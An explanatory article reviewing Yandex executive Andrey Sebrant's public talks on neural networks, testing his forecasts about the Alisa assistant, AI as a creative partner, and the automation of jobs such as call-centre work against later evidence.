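# Andrey Sebrant's public lectures on neural networks and the future of technology

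## Who Andrey Sebrant is and what record his talks have left

Andrey Sebrant is a Russian marketing executive and former laser physicist who explains machine learning to people outside the field. He joined Yandex, the company behind Russia's best-known search engine, in 2004 and still worked there in October 2024. In lectures and interviews he has told students, advertisers and software developers how neural networks learn, what work may remain for people and why so many people distrust the technology. He has also taught at the Higher School of Economics, a university in Moscow, and hosted his own podcast.

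### From laser physics to Yandex

The most detailed account of his career is Webit's *Andrey Sebrant*, a speaker's biography from a technology conference. Sebrant was a researcher in laser physics in the late 1980s and moved into the internet business when it was new in Russia. He ran marketing at GlasNet, one of the country's first internet companies, and edited the Russian pages of About.com, an American web portal. He also supervised production and planning at another portal, which the biography does not name but describes as the largest in Europe at the time. In 2002 he became editor-in-chief of the *Russian Journal of Internet Marketing*. He spent four years at Yandex as director of special projects in the marketing department, and became director of product marketing in 2008, a post that covered strategic planning, product development and market research.

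Sebrant's work in physics and his work on the internet probably overlapped for a while. The entry *Sebrant, Andrei Yulianovich* in Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of scientific papers, lists a 1995 paper on how plasma affects the absorption of laser light in a gas, with Sebrant as one of eight authors. This is very likely the same man, given the rare name and the field. Papers often appear well after the work is done, so the date doesn't show when he left the laboratory.

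Sources differ on his degree. The University of Belgrade (2024) introduced him as a Candidate of Physical and Mathematical Sciences, the Russian qualification closest to a PhD. Webcertain's *Discovering Opportunities In AI And Machine Learning*, an undated summary of an interview for marketers, calls him "a doctor of physics", which in Russia would mean a higher degree. The Belgrade wording is more precise and probably correct. Webcertain also lists him as a board member of IAB Russia, an advertising trade body.

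His job title has changed too. He was director of product marketing until at least 2017, director of marketing services in March 2023, and director of strategic marketing in October 2024. He trained as a physicist and works alongside the engineers who build Yandex's systems, but nothing in the published accounts of his career suggests that he builds them himself.

### What Yandex sells

Yandex launched its search engine in 1997 and has since added maps, online shopping, food delivery, streaming and, in 2017, the voice assistant Alisa. In 2025 it had about 37,000 employees and revenue of roughly 1.5 trillion roubles, or 20 billion dollars. Its Dutch parent company finished selling the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in July 2024, three months before Sebrant's Belgrade lecture.

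For most of Sebrant's time at Yandex, the company made its money from advertising. He said so in an interview with the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, apparently in late 2015. He explained that Yandex sold internet advertising to hundreds of thousands of companies, most of them small or medium-sized, and ran educational projects for people it might hire, advertisers, and outside programmers who build on its services. He said Yandex had to teach advertisers itself because the product kept changing, no textbooks covered it, and universities taught marketing badly. Otherwise, "ignorant clients" might buy something that disappointed them and never come back.

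He was talking about company courses and did not mention his own lectures, but the same commercial logic applies to them, since people who understand machine learning and are not afraid of it make better customers for a firm whose products run on it. By 2026 the firm was also using "AI" in product names. The Russian technology news site CNews mentions a new service called "Alisa AI for business" in *Создана спецкомпания, куда «Яндекс» отправит миллиарды, заработанные на «убийце» Microsoft 365* (2026). Yandex has a lot of money at stake in AI. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue grew by 12% on the year before, but operating earnings in its personal-services division fell by 46%, partly because of spending on AI, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» потерял в прибыли из-за увлечений ИИ и музыки* (2026).

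Sebrant sometimes takes his examples from the work of his employer, Yandex, though this does not make his explanations wrong. When he told ITMO.NEWS, the news site of ITMO University in Saint Petersburg, that robots were taking over from call-centre operators, he cited Yandex and Elena, the phone company Megafon's robot consultant, which ran on Yandex technology.

### The technology he explains

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In search, the examples come from user behavior, which Sebrant described to RIAC. If someone opens a site from the list of results and never returns to the query, Yandex counts that in the site's favor. If the person comes straight back and tries the next link, the site probably wasn't what they needed, at least for that person. There are hundreds of such signals, and no programmer could write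 a rule for every combination of query, page and user. Engineers can instead give a program millions of past cases. The program predicts which page will satisfy the searcher, compares its prediction with what people did, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error.

A neural network is a machine-learning system made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by connection strengths, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the connection strengths until the outputs match the examples. A large network has billions of these strengths, and no engineer chose any of them individually, so people can use its results without readily being able to explain how it reached them. Neural networks are decades old. Wide interest in them dates from 2012, when University of Toronto researchers entered one in an image-recognition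 contest and it scored about 85%, according to an ITMO.NEWS report on a 2023 meetup.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Gubanov (2026) stresses in *Большие языковые модели*, a set of lecture slides from a Russian research institute, that a basic model only assigns probabilities to the tokens that could come next in a given text. Tokens are words or fragments of words. To write a paragraph, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Further training turns this model into an assistant that follows instructions. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made LLMs famous. Yandex released its own model, YandexGPT, in 2023, according to Yandex's *History*.

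LLMs are one kind of generative AI, which produces text, images, music or code instead of only sorting or ranking what exists. Most of Sebrant's examples from 2017 and 2018 involved sorting or ranking, in web search, card payment checks and medical records. But even then he liked to cite song lyrics and a melody that Yandex's networks had generated.

### The podcast

When asked why he had started a podcast, Sebrant first told ITMO.NEWS, "Damned if I know," then explained that people around him were making podcasts and inviting him as a guest. He was often bored because the hosts asked what he considered obvious questions, such as when robots would enslave humanity and how Yandex's driverless cars would solve the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to steer a runaway vehicle away from several people and into one. The questions amused him at first but later annoyed him, and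 he eventually decided that if he wanted to talk about something, he should do it himself.

Sebrant recorded his podcast with a recorder and a couple of microphones that he carried in his backpack, and thought a studio unnecessary. He read up a little on guests he did not know and otherwise improvised, reasoning that nobody plans a conversation with an interesting stranger. His guests included Dimitri Ozerkov, who ran the contemporary art department at the Hermitage museum and a master's programme in art and science at ITMO, and Alexandr Kapitonov of ITMO, who called himself a "progressor". In the science fiction of the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, a progressor is an envoy from an advanced civilisation who tries to raise a backward one to its level. The interviewer suggested that the podcast was also a kind of progressorship, but Sebrant did not take up the title.

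The two questions that bored him both concern danger from machines, and he set up his own programme partly to get away from them. Most of his recorded remarks on the subject therefore come from times when an interviewer raised it.

### The documented occasions

Several of the texts are undated and can be dated only from their contents. The RIAC interview refers to a meeting of BRICS ministers on 22 October, which took place in Moscow in 2015. ITMO.NEWS reported a talk by Sebrant on the professions of the future without saying when or where he gave it. The report mentions a recent cover of *The Economist* on the death of the combustion engine, which ran in August 2017, and a Moscow screening of the film *AlphaGo* due "this fall", so the talk dates from the late summer or autumn of 2017.

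The interview at ITMO's winter school probably dates from February 2018. Sebrant refers to a Microsoft book on the skills people will need, published about a month before. This is very probably *The Future Computed*, which came out in January 2018. The interviewer also mentions recent discussions at Davos, where the World Economic Forum meets each January.

The podcast interview is harder to date. Sebrant says he will be back for the St. Petersburg International Economic Forum, which is normally held in June, so he was speaking in the first part of a year. The organisers cancelled the forum in 2020 and held it in 2021, so 2021 is the most likely year, but he could have said the same thing in early 2020, before the cancellation.

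The ChatGPT meetup took place on 28 March and can safely be dated to 2023, because the report discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Two other talks have full dates. Yandex (2017) lists Sebrant's presentation "Under the Hood" at its own advertising conference, and the University of Belgrade's announcement of his lecture also gives the hour and the room.

| Date | Occasion and place | Audience | Sebrant's role | What survives |
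|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 (inferred) | Interview with RIAC | Readers of a foreign-policy site | Interviewee, for Yandex | Full interview in English |
| 20 and 22 June 2017 | Yandex Expert Summit, London and Berlin | Advertisers and business partners | Speaker and interviewee | One-sentence summary; Yandex also posted videos |
| Late summer or autumn 2017 (inferred) | Talk on future professions, place unknown | Unknown | Speaker | ITMO.NEWS report, nearly all paraphrase |
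| About February 2018 (inferred) | "It's Your Call!" winter school, ITMO | Students who had done well in a national competition | Lecturer, then interviewee | Interview in English; ITMO.NEWS also linked to a Russian recording of the lecture |
| Probably spring 2021 (inferred) | Open recording of his podcast, ITMO | Open to visitors | Host, then interviewee | Interview in English |
| 28 March 2023 | ChatGPT meetup, ITMO | Several dozen students and developers | Moderator | ITMO.NEWS report with one direct quotation from him |
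| 25 October 2024 | Lecture at the Faculty of Electrical Engineering, University of Belgrade | Unstated | Lecturer | Abstract of four sentences |

### Limits of the record

Very little of this is Sebrant's own wording. The three interviews come closest because they print his answers at length, but the ITMO texts read like translations from Russian, and the winter-school page misspells his name once. The report of the 2017 talk is less reliable. It has two direct quotations, and the rest is the reporter's paraphrase. Whole paragraphs have no attribution, so readers often cannot tell Sebrant's claims from the reporter's interpretation. At least one line, "Internet spam is a self-learning system," seems garbled, and he was presumably talking about spam filters.

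ITMO is also a friendly host. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development and the main speaker in the report of the 2023 meetup, headed a joint ITMO-Yandex master's programme. ITMO's interviewers asked Sebrant some awkward questions about mistrust of unexplained medical systems and about small shops that delivery apps drive out of business, but none asked how his employer's interests might influence his answers.

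The bigger difficulty is that all the long texts date from before ChatGPT. The later record consists of one quotation and two paraphrased remarks from the 2023 meetup, about whether the excitement would last and how to keep one's job, and the Belgrade abstract, about AI in everyday software and robots. Neither source mentions the dangers of AI. Sebrant may have lost interest in the subject, he may have covered it in the hour-long lecture but not in the abstract, or perhaps nobody asked. His talks may also differ because of their audiences, since he would probably not give advertisers in London and prize-winning students in Russia the same talk.

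His present position is also uncertain. The Belgrade announcement is the latest evidence for his post at Yandex and his professorship at the Higher School of Economics, and no lecture of his from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. He may well have continued speaking in Russian, and the places to check would be the podcast episodes, the winter-school recording and his Telegram channel, TechSparks. Yandex staff still give talks of this kind. Культура.РФ's *Нейросети для начинающих* (2026) announced a beginners' webinar for 25 November 2026 in which Yury Kim, a project manager at the company, would explain how neural networks work and why people need not fear them.

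## How machines learn and who can foresee what they will do

Sebrant's main explanation of machine learning comes from his 2017 talk on future professions, as ITMO.NEWS reported it. He said people learn in school that a programmer decides what needs doing and writes it as a sequence of orders for the computer to follow, and they find it hard to imagine a machine working any other way. He thought a child learning a language was a better comparison. Children play with their friends, read graffiti, listen to cartoons and slowly begin to speak without lessons on tenses or conjugations, and they can't explain how the language works. In Sebrant's account, machines learn in the same way and do their tasks without understanding how they do them.

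### What the comparison gets right

Playing the board game Go well is a good example of a skill without stated rules. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Strong players rely heavily on intuition, and many researchers thought it impossible to write down, or even to learn, a formula that tells good moves from bad ones.

In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 27 million positions from human games, each paired with the move the player chose. They gave it basic facts about the board, such as which moves were legal, and one simple tactical pattern, but no advice on strategy. On new positions, the network predicted the player's move 55% of the time, about as well as a very strong amateur. It beat GnuGo, a traditional Go program, in 97%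 of games without looking ahead. A much smaller three-layer network won only 3.4%.

Like children, such systems also pick up the habits of whoever they learn from. Most of the Go games came from weaker players, so the researchers gave the network each player's rank and could later have it play like a strong one. Yandex's voice assistant, Alisa, learned from hundreds of thousands of conversations between internet users, and people complained that it was insolent. Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS in early 2018 that Alisa talked that way because people do online.

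### Where the comparison fails

Machines need far more examples than children do. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. The gap in language is wider. If a child hears 20,000 words a day, they will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than a hundred thousand times as much.

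Sebrant knew that machines need a lot of data. In the 2018 interview he gave the example of cardiograms, most of which were still on paper. A machine would also need records of how doctors treated each patient and how the patient fared years later, whereas a child learns to talk without such an archive.

Language models and children also learn from mistakes differently. During training, a language model is shown the right answer after every guess, trillions of times. Parents correct their children, but often they respond to what the child meant. The child finds out that a word was wrong when somebody laughs or hands over the wrong toy.

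AlphaGo's later training was a little closer to this. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain that their team at Google DeepMind first trained the program on 30 million human moves, then had its networks play each other and learn by trial and error from wins and losses, without expert moves to copy.

Children also have bodies, so they learn the word "hot" near a stove and "give" while reaching for something, whereas a model trained only on text processes these words only alongside other words. Children also keep learning as they talk, while the connection strengths of an assistant like ChatGPT normally stay fixed during a conversation. This limit matters for Sebrant's forecasts about Alisa.

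The idea of a childlike machine dates back to at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that researchers might imitate a child's mind instead of an adult's. But according to IQ.HSE, a magazine of the university where Sebrant taught, AI developed in a completely different way, and for decades researchers saw the child's mind as an unnecessary intermediate step. Sebrant's comparison describes well what a trained machine can do, but not how it learned to do it.

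### The claim that insiders forecast better

In the same 2017 talk, Sebrant claimed that people who work at technology companies are better at predicting the future than other commentators. His argument, as ITMO.NEWS reported it, comes down to four premises:

1. The near future will come largely from projects that companies have already started.
2. People at these companies know about the projects, including those of their competitors.
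3. They also know what the projects will lead to.
4. Experts in the humanities are more skeptical, partly because they cannot imagine machines doing intellectual work.

The third premise is the weakest. Engineers know what their team is trying and what worked last month, but if they already knew the result, they would not need to do the research. They also know less about their competitors' work, since companies keep secrets. The whole argument is weaker for longer-range forecasts, because many of the projects that will matter in ten years do not exist yet.

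As evidence, Sebrant said that in 2014 staff of *Wired* and the *Wall Street Journal* claimed a machine would need at least ten years to win at Go, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The *Wall Street Journal* forecast is hard to trace. The *Wired* forecast is almost certainly from a May 2014 article by Alan Levinovitz, who got the estimate from Rémi Coulom, the programmer of Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time. Coulom guessed that it might take ten years and added that he did not like making predictions. So Levinovitz was reporting the opinion of an expert who built such programs, which counts against Sebrant's claim.

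Other specialists were wrong too. David Fotland, an Amazon engineer who had written a Go program, called AlphaGo's leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. David Levy, who had worked on game-playing programs for most of his adult life, admitted in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been telling people a computer would reach world-champion level in about 2035.

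Levy had made a better prediction about chess. In 1968 he bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie, two leading AI researchers, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. That time the researchers were wrong, because they expected computers to improve faster than they did.

The people working on AlphaGo did have an advantage in Go. Silver and Hassabis report that it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in private in October 2015. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. For more than three months, its staff knew about the win and Fotland, at Amazon, did not, so Sebrant's argument fits them.

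But anyone who read research papers could have seen some of this coming. Maddison and colleagues published their result in December 2014, seven months after the *Wired* article, and wrote that further improvement seemed possible. The strongest earlier programs had predicted only 35% to 39% of expert moves, and Clark and Storkey had independently reached 44% with a smaller network. Following the research closely was probably a better way to foresee this than working at a technology company.

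### Evidence from other forecasts

Go is only one case, and Sebrant chose it. A broader test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions on AI, climate and other subjects. Some were experts in these fields and others were "superforecasters" with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions. Four concerned AI achievements that later happened, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI on these questions, but the experts were closer, giving the outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters.

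The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect more progress than other people do, which helps when a field moves fast and hurts when it moves slowly. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The comparison tests Sebrant's claim only indirectly, since an expert in a field doesn't necessarily know what companies are planning.

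AI researchers have also changed their forecasts a lot. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a machine to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while those surveyed in 2019 expected it by 2034. But 49 researchers who answered both surveys pushed their date for machines that outperform people at every task later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people that shift could be due to chance.

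Inside knowledge does not settle when powerful AI will arrive. People with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND that language models drafted and people checked. The report also notes that researchers at AI companies have an incentive to emphasize how much AI contributes to their work.

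Even people who use a technology every day can misjudge it. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the programmers were wrong about their own work, which they knew better than anyone.

### Two forecasts about Alisa

In early 2018, Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS that Alisa, a product he knew from the inside, could keep up a conversation but could not go back to something from ten turns earlier. If a user said "Alisa, find my husband", talked about fishing for a while and then asked about the husband again, Alisa would give an arbitrary answer. He said fixing this would take years and called it "an entirely computational issue", because Yandex did not have the physical resources.

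The other forecast was about personal assistants. Users complained that Alisa spoke to everyone the same way and never learned what interested them. Sebrant answered that 50 million custom Alisas would be too complex and expensive. They would need more computing power and better algorithms, and he saw no way to build them within two years. He was allowing for growth when he said 50 million, since Alisa had 30 million monthly users on its first anniversary later that year, according to Yandex's *Our Intelligent Assistant Alice Turns One*.

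He was right about the timing of both. Yandex first added a large language model to Alisa in 2023. In 2024 it released a version that ran entirely on such a model and advertised that this version understood the context of a conversation. There is no sign that Yandex had built personal Alisas by early 2020. These were fairly safe forecasts, though, because "years" is a loose deadline and insiders can more easily know what their company can't do soon than what the whole field will do later.

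He was only partly right about the cause. Many older language networks read a text one word at a time and compressed what they had read into a fixed-length list of numbers, so early details tended to get lost. In June 2017, researchers at Google published a different design, the transformer, on which today's LLMs are based. A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every token and can use all of them when it predicts the next token. The software gives the model the whole conversation each time, so the model can still use the mention of the husband from ten turns ago.

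This takes a lot of computing power. In a basic transformer, each token is compared with itself and every token before it, so a text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons in each unit that does this work. A chat of 500 tokens needs about 125,000 comparisons. One of 100,000 tokens is 200 times longer but needs about 5 billion comparisons, 40,000 times as many. Sebrant had good reason to worry about hardware, but the models also needed a better design. Even in 2025, a speaker at a Yandex machine learning conference described the memory of LLMs as underdeveloped "despite all the available computing power".

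Personal assistants became possible in a way that his answer did not anticipate. Companies use the same model for everyone rather than building a separate one for each user, and the software saves short notes about each person, such as a preference or a husband's name. When the person comes back, the software finds the relevant notes and adds them to the text that the model reads before answering. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on saved notes, past chats, files and connected apps, but it does not remember every detail.

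The difference in storage is enormous. Assume that one model takes up 10 gigabytes and one user's notes take up 8 kilobytes, enough for roughly 600 words of Russian:

| Approach | Assumed size per user | Total for 50 million users |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each user | 10 GB | 500 petabytes |
| One shared model with notes | 8 KB | 400 GB, plus 10 GB for the model |

The separate models would fill 25,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, while the notes would fit on a laptop. Each personal model would also need its own training, and few users talk to an assistant enough to provide the data. The model has to process the notes again in each conversation, but 600 words is very little for a modern LLM.

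Notes can also go out of date, as when a user gets divorced. OpenAI's *Более прочная основа для памяти ChatGPT* lists staleness and accuracy among the problems the company ran into when it applied memory to hundreds of millions of users over many years.

Yandex relaunched its assistant as Alisa AI in the autumn of 2025. After an update in June 2026, it could remember important things from a conversation, adapt to the user's style and carry a task through to a result, according to CNews' *Большое обновление «Алисы AI»* (2026). In July, IXBT.com reported that users could interrupt it mid-word. By November, Yandex's app and browser were suggesting topics that might interest each user, CNews reported. These features are close to what people were asking for in 2018. However, the reports describe what Yandex says the product does and don't show how often Alisa remembers the right thing.

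Sebrant also made a smaller prediction in 2018, when Alisa had separate modes for chatting and searching and users had to ask it to switch. He expected the two modes to merge until nobody noticed the difference. By 2026 the same chat used both a language model and a search model, so he seems to have been right about that too.

### The 2024 lecture and general-purpose robots

The abstract of Sebrant's October 2024 lecture in Belgrade, published by the University of Belgrade, calls the competition between powerful LLMs "captivating" but says that less visible developments are shaping the future of IT. It gives search, image editing and operating systems as examples of products with AI built in, and predicts that this integration will speed up. It also says that AI is moving into many kinds of robots, which makes "artificial general robotics" as exciting a goal as artificial general intelligence.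 Sebrant presumably meant robots that can do many different jobs, including ones they were not built for.

The abstract has no dates or numbers, so it is harder to check than Sebrant's forecasts about Alisa. AI was already part of search and image editing when he gave the lecture, and the topic suggestions in Yandex's browser are a later example of the same trend. The part about robots is bolder, but it only describes general-purpose robots as an exciting goal and doesn't predict when anyone will build them.

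## Machines as partners and the future of work

In the 2017 talk where he compared machines with children learning to speak, Sebrant said Yandex had given "direct proof" that machines are "our equal partners in regard to intellectual activity", according to ITMO.NEWS. He called them companions rather than enemies or rivals. He said algorithms work with the artist or musician on tasks that need a lot of creativity, and replace people on tasks that need none.

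As proof, Sebrant cited two works made with neural networks by Alexey Tikhonov and Ivan Yamshchikov, whom ITMO.NEWS described as Yandex analysts. One was "404", an album with generated lyrics, and the other was a piece in the style of the Russian composer Alexander Scriabin.

### How people and networks made the two works

The album "404" came out in 2016 under the band name Neural Defence, as a tribute to Civil Defence, Egor Letov's Russian punk band. *Guess who?* (Tikhonov and Yamshchikov, 2018) describes the kind of network behind the lyrics, though the album may have used an earlier version. This older type of language model tends to lose details from earlier in the text, so the two researchers fed in the name of the author it was imitating at every word to keep it in the right style. They also gave it the spelling and sound of each word.

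The researchers trained the network on 330,000 Russian texts by 1,700 authors. In one test, a network trained on all the authors and instructed to imitate one did better than a network trained on that author alone. The researchers then showed short verses to 178 people and asked whether each was by one of four poets or a neural network. People attributed 40% of the Letov imitations to Letov, compared with 61% of his real verses. They attributed 35% of his real verses to the neural network. But the researchers had removed generated verses with mistakes before the survey, so the results apply to the network's better work.

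People did even more sorting for the album. In *I Feel You*, Yamshchikov and Tikhonov explain that the raw output contained errors and nonsense, and that a human "cherry-picked" the final texts from it. Their next album, a tribute to the American band Nirvana, whose singer Kurt Cobain died in 1994, includes the generated line "A god, who's always welcome to Iraq!" The network probably picked up Iraq from the many other songwriters it had learned from, but the researchers kept the line because they felt sure that Cobain would have sung about the Iraq war.

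The Scriabin piece needed a different network, which *Music Generation with Variational Recurrent Autoencoder Supported by History* (Yamshchikov and Tikhonov, 2017) describes in detail. One part of the network compresses a melody into a short list of numbers. Another part turns such a list back into a melody note by note, taking into account the notes it has already produced, so a new list gives a new melody.

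The researchers trained it on more than 15,000 tracks and made many choices about what it could learn. They left out how loudly each note was played, moved all the tracks to the same range and threw away the most repetitive ones. Some of the output was still dull or off the beat, so they asked people to rate more than 1,000 tracks from 1 to 5 and used the ratings to train an automatic filter.

The network produced only single-line melodies. Maria Chernova, a composer who knew Scriabin's work well, selected from them and arranged the result for strings and theremin, an electronic instrument played without touching it. Much of Scriabin's fame rests on his harmonies, and here the harmony must have come from Chernova. Musicians performed the piece for two thousand people at Yandex's conference in May 2017. An announcement that seems to be from Yandex, which ILYA (2017) reposted in *Peter Termen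 plays NN music on YaC-2017*, understates Chernova's part by crediting the network with writing the music and her with helping on the arrangement.

### Whether "equal partner" fits

The networks did contribute something, since nobody would have deliberately written the line about Iraq for a Nirvana tribute. Both Chernova and the theremin player, Pyotr Termen, told the researchers that they had felt a "meaningful, personal interaction with another entity". By "partner", Sebrant probably meant a tool that can surprise its user rather than one that only carries out orders.

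The word "equal" is much harder to defend. People decided whom to imitate, what to train the network on, which lines and melodies were good, and what the audience would hear. The network could not reject a bad verse or explain why it preferred a good one. If Tikhonov and Yamshchikov had published the raw output, few listeners would have considered it the work of an equal.

Sebrant was also close to the project. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov thank him in *I Feel You* for his "constant support and enthusiasm", and he ran product marketing at the company that put on the concert. Two works chosen by their makers show that people can make art with a neural network, but they fall well short of proving that the two are equals.

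### AI that supplies the main ideas

By 2026, AI was doing a much larger share of some creative work. On 23 November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. If a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins them all.

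Programmers have had fast methods for this for a long time. The running time of the best earlier method that used no random choices grew very slightly faster than the size of the network. Removing that small excess had been a famous open problem for decades, and Aaronson's wife, Dana, had worked on it for about two years. The new algorithm solves the problem. The researchers write that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

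| | "404" | Scriabin piece | Spanning-tree algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material or main ideas | Network | Network | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Choosing or checking | A person picked the lyrics | Chernova picked the melodies | The three authors verified the work |
| Finishing | Musicians turned the lyrics into songs | Chernova arranged, musicians performed | The three authors simplified and clarified |

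The contributions were very different in the two cases, although the columns look alike. The lyrics network produced many verses, which became an album only because somebody with taste went through them. GPT-6.2 Astra produced the solution to a problem that experts had failed to solve. The term "equal partner" may have overstated the machine's contribution in 2017, and it arguably overstates the people's contribution in the GPT-6.2 Astra case.

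The case seems to fit Sebrant's rule, since the task needed creativity and people worked on it with a machine. But the rule is reassuring only if people keep the creative part, which it doesn't guarantee. People also can't rely on checking as their role. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Aaronson writes that this makes them more certain than a journal would normally require. He credits the AI with solving the problem. So AI can also come close to replacing people in creative work, at least those who would otherwise have looked for the proof.

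### Advice for workers

Sebrant ended the 2017 talk with rules for "survival". People should expect to learn new trades all their lives, because many occupations will disappear within their workers' lifetimes. They should work well in teams of creative people and creative machines, know how to teach both people and algorithms, and have the courage to delegate tasks to machines. As a warning, he cited students who were still writing papers on car engine design and fuels, although he said new laws would end sales of combustion cars in Europe between 2025 and 2050.

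Sebrant thought that new professions were the safest, since machines have to learn from somebody. That made sense at the time, because a new job has left no examples to train a network on. The argument is weaker for LLMs, which can attempt a task from a written description. ITMO.NEWS reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could produce code for a website that way. The same article named prompt engineers, who specialise in wording requests to an AI, as a new profession, but newness alone seems a poor reason to call that job safe. New professions also stop being new, so anyone who follows this advice has to keep changing professions.

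Sebrant's other safe category was work that depends on emotional intelligence, such as that of psychologists and nannies. In early 2018 he extended the point to programmers, telling ITMO.NEWS that even a very talented one would be little use on serious projects if colleagues could not stand working with him. He also recommended studying a second subject far from the first, such as art history. He took this partly from a recent Microsoft book. This advice is more likely to last than the advice about new professions, because it doesn't depend on how much data a machine needs.

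### Call-centre operators and drones

In 2018 an interviewer cited a McKinsey forecast that up to 800 million people might lose their jobs by 2030, and asked Sebrant how to persuade them to retrain. Sebrant gave the example of call-centre operators. He said that the job was boring, that nobody had dreamed of it as a child, and that companies including Yandex had long been replacing operators with robots. He suggested that operators could become drone operators instead, a job that might be far more exciting, needed no special skills and would take a couple of months to learn.

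He was right that automation would reduce this kind of work, but it took years. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by a company that analyses workforce data, puts the worldwide peak in December 2023, almost six years after the interview. Employment has since fallen by 5.3%. It was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after no year-on-year fall in any previous quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The timing alone can't prove that chatbots caused it, but a general slump would not explain the pattern in middle-income countries. Call centre employment there had grown in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while the other work kept growing.

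Sebrant's forecast about where the operators would go has done worse. Among those in middle-income countries who changed jobs, Revelio Labs found the following:

| New job | Share of movers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Technical support, customer success, or software and data | 10.8% | Median up 7% to 13% |
| Other customer service, sales or office work | Half | Usually lower |

Revelio Labs does not single out drone operation as a job that people moved into. More importantly, only about one in nine of those who changed jobs reached the better-paid office jobs. Sebrant may have meant drones only as an illustration, but he used them to show that the next job would probably be more interesting and quick to learn. Retraining in two months does not help much if few employers are hiring for the new job, or if thousands of other former operators have taken the same course.

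The Philippines is one of the world's main suppliers of call-centre work, and its industry has continued to grow. Contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. The figures come from the industry's association and cover more than call centres, so they don't directly contradict the global decline. Work may also be moving between countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune (2026) that companies can hire across borders more easily when software handles the language. Punongbayan adds that the association has cut its 2028 target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, partly because the old target was too ambitious.

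Eight years after Sebrant called the job uncreative and therefore replaceable, well over a million people in one country were still doing it or something close to it. His own categories may help explain why. He complained that many callers asked Elena, Megafon's robot, to put them through to a human. Some were surely just prejudiced against robots, but others had a problem that upset them or that the robot could not solve. Calming an angry customer takes emotional intelligence, which Sebrant had listed as a safe skill, so a job can be boring for the person doing it and still be hard to automate completely.

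### The peasants who left the land

In an ITMO.NEWS interview, probably from 2021, the interviewer told Sebrant that people said every new delivery app closed ten food stalls nearby. He replied that people had been making this complaint for hundreds of years. Peasants once made up 80% of the population and fed everybody else, he said, and farming was both their livelihood and their moral role. Machines replaced the small plots, but "there was no moral catastrophe". He said that fewer than 10% of people in developed countries now farm, yet they produce enough to export.

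Sebrant conceded that some people had taken to drink when machines replaced horses, and that some shopkeepers would lose their shops. But he said this would happen gradually, and he was sure the villagers who moved to the cities lived richer and more interesting lives than their ancestors. He suggested that the shopkeepers' children might one day think of running a small shop as we think of ploughing from childhood until death.

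The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks that losing a common occupation must ruin a society, but a much poorer answer to the shopkeeper. Sebrant compared migrants with their ancestors and shopkeepers with their children, so the person who lost the old livelihood was not always the person who got the better one.

The economic historian Robert Allen showed how long the gap can last in *Engels' Pause* (2009), a study of Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Over the 60 years from 1780 to 1840, longer than most working lives, output per worker rose by about 46% but real wages by only about 12%. Most of the gain went to the owners of capital. Wages caught up after 1840 and then grew faster than output. Other historians have found somewhat better wage growth in the early years, so the length of the pause is debatable.

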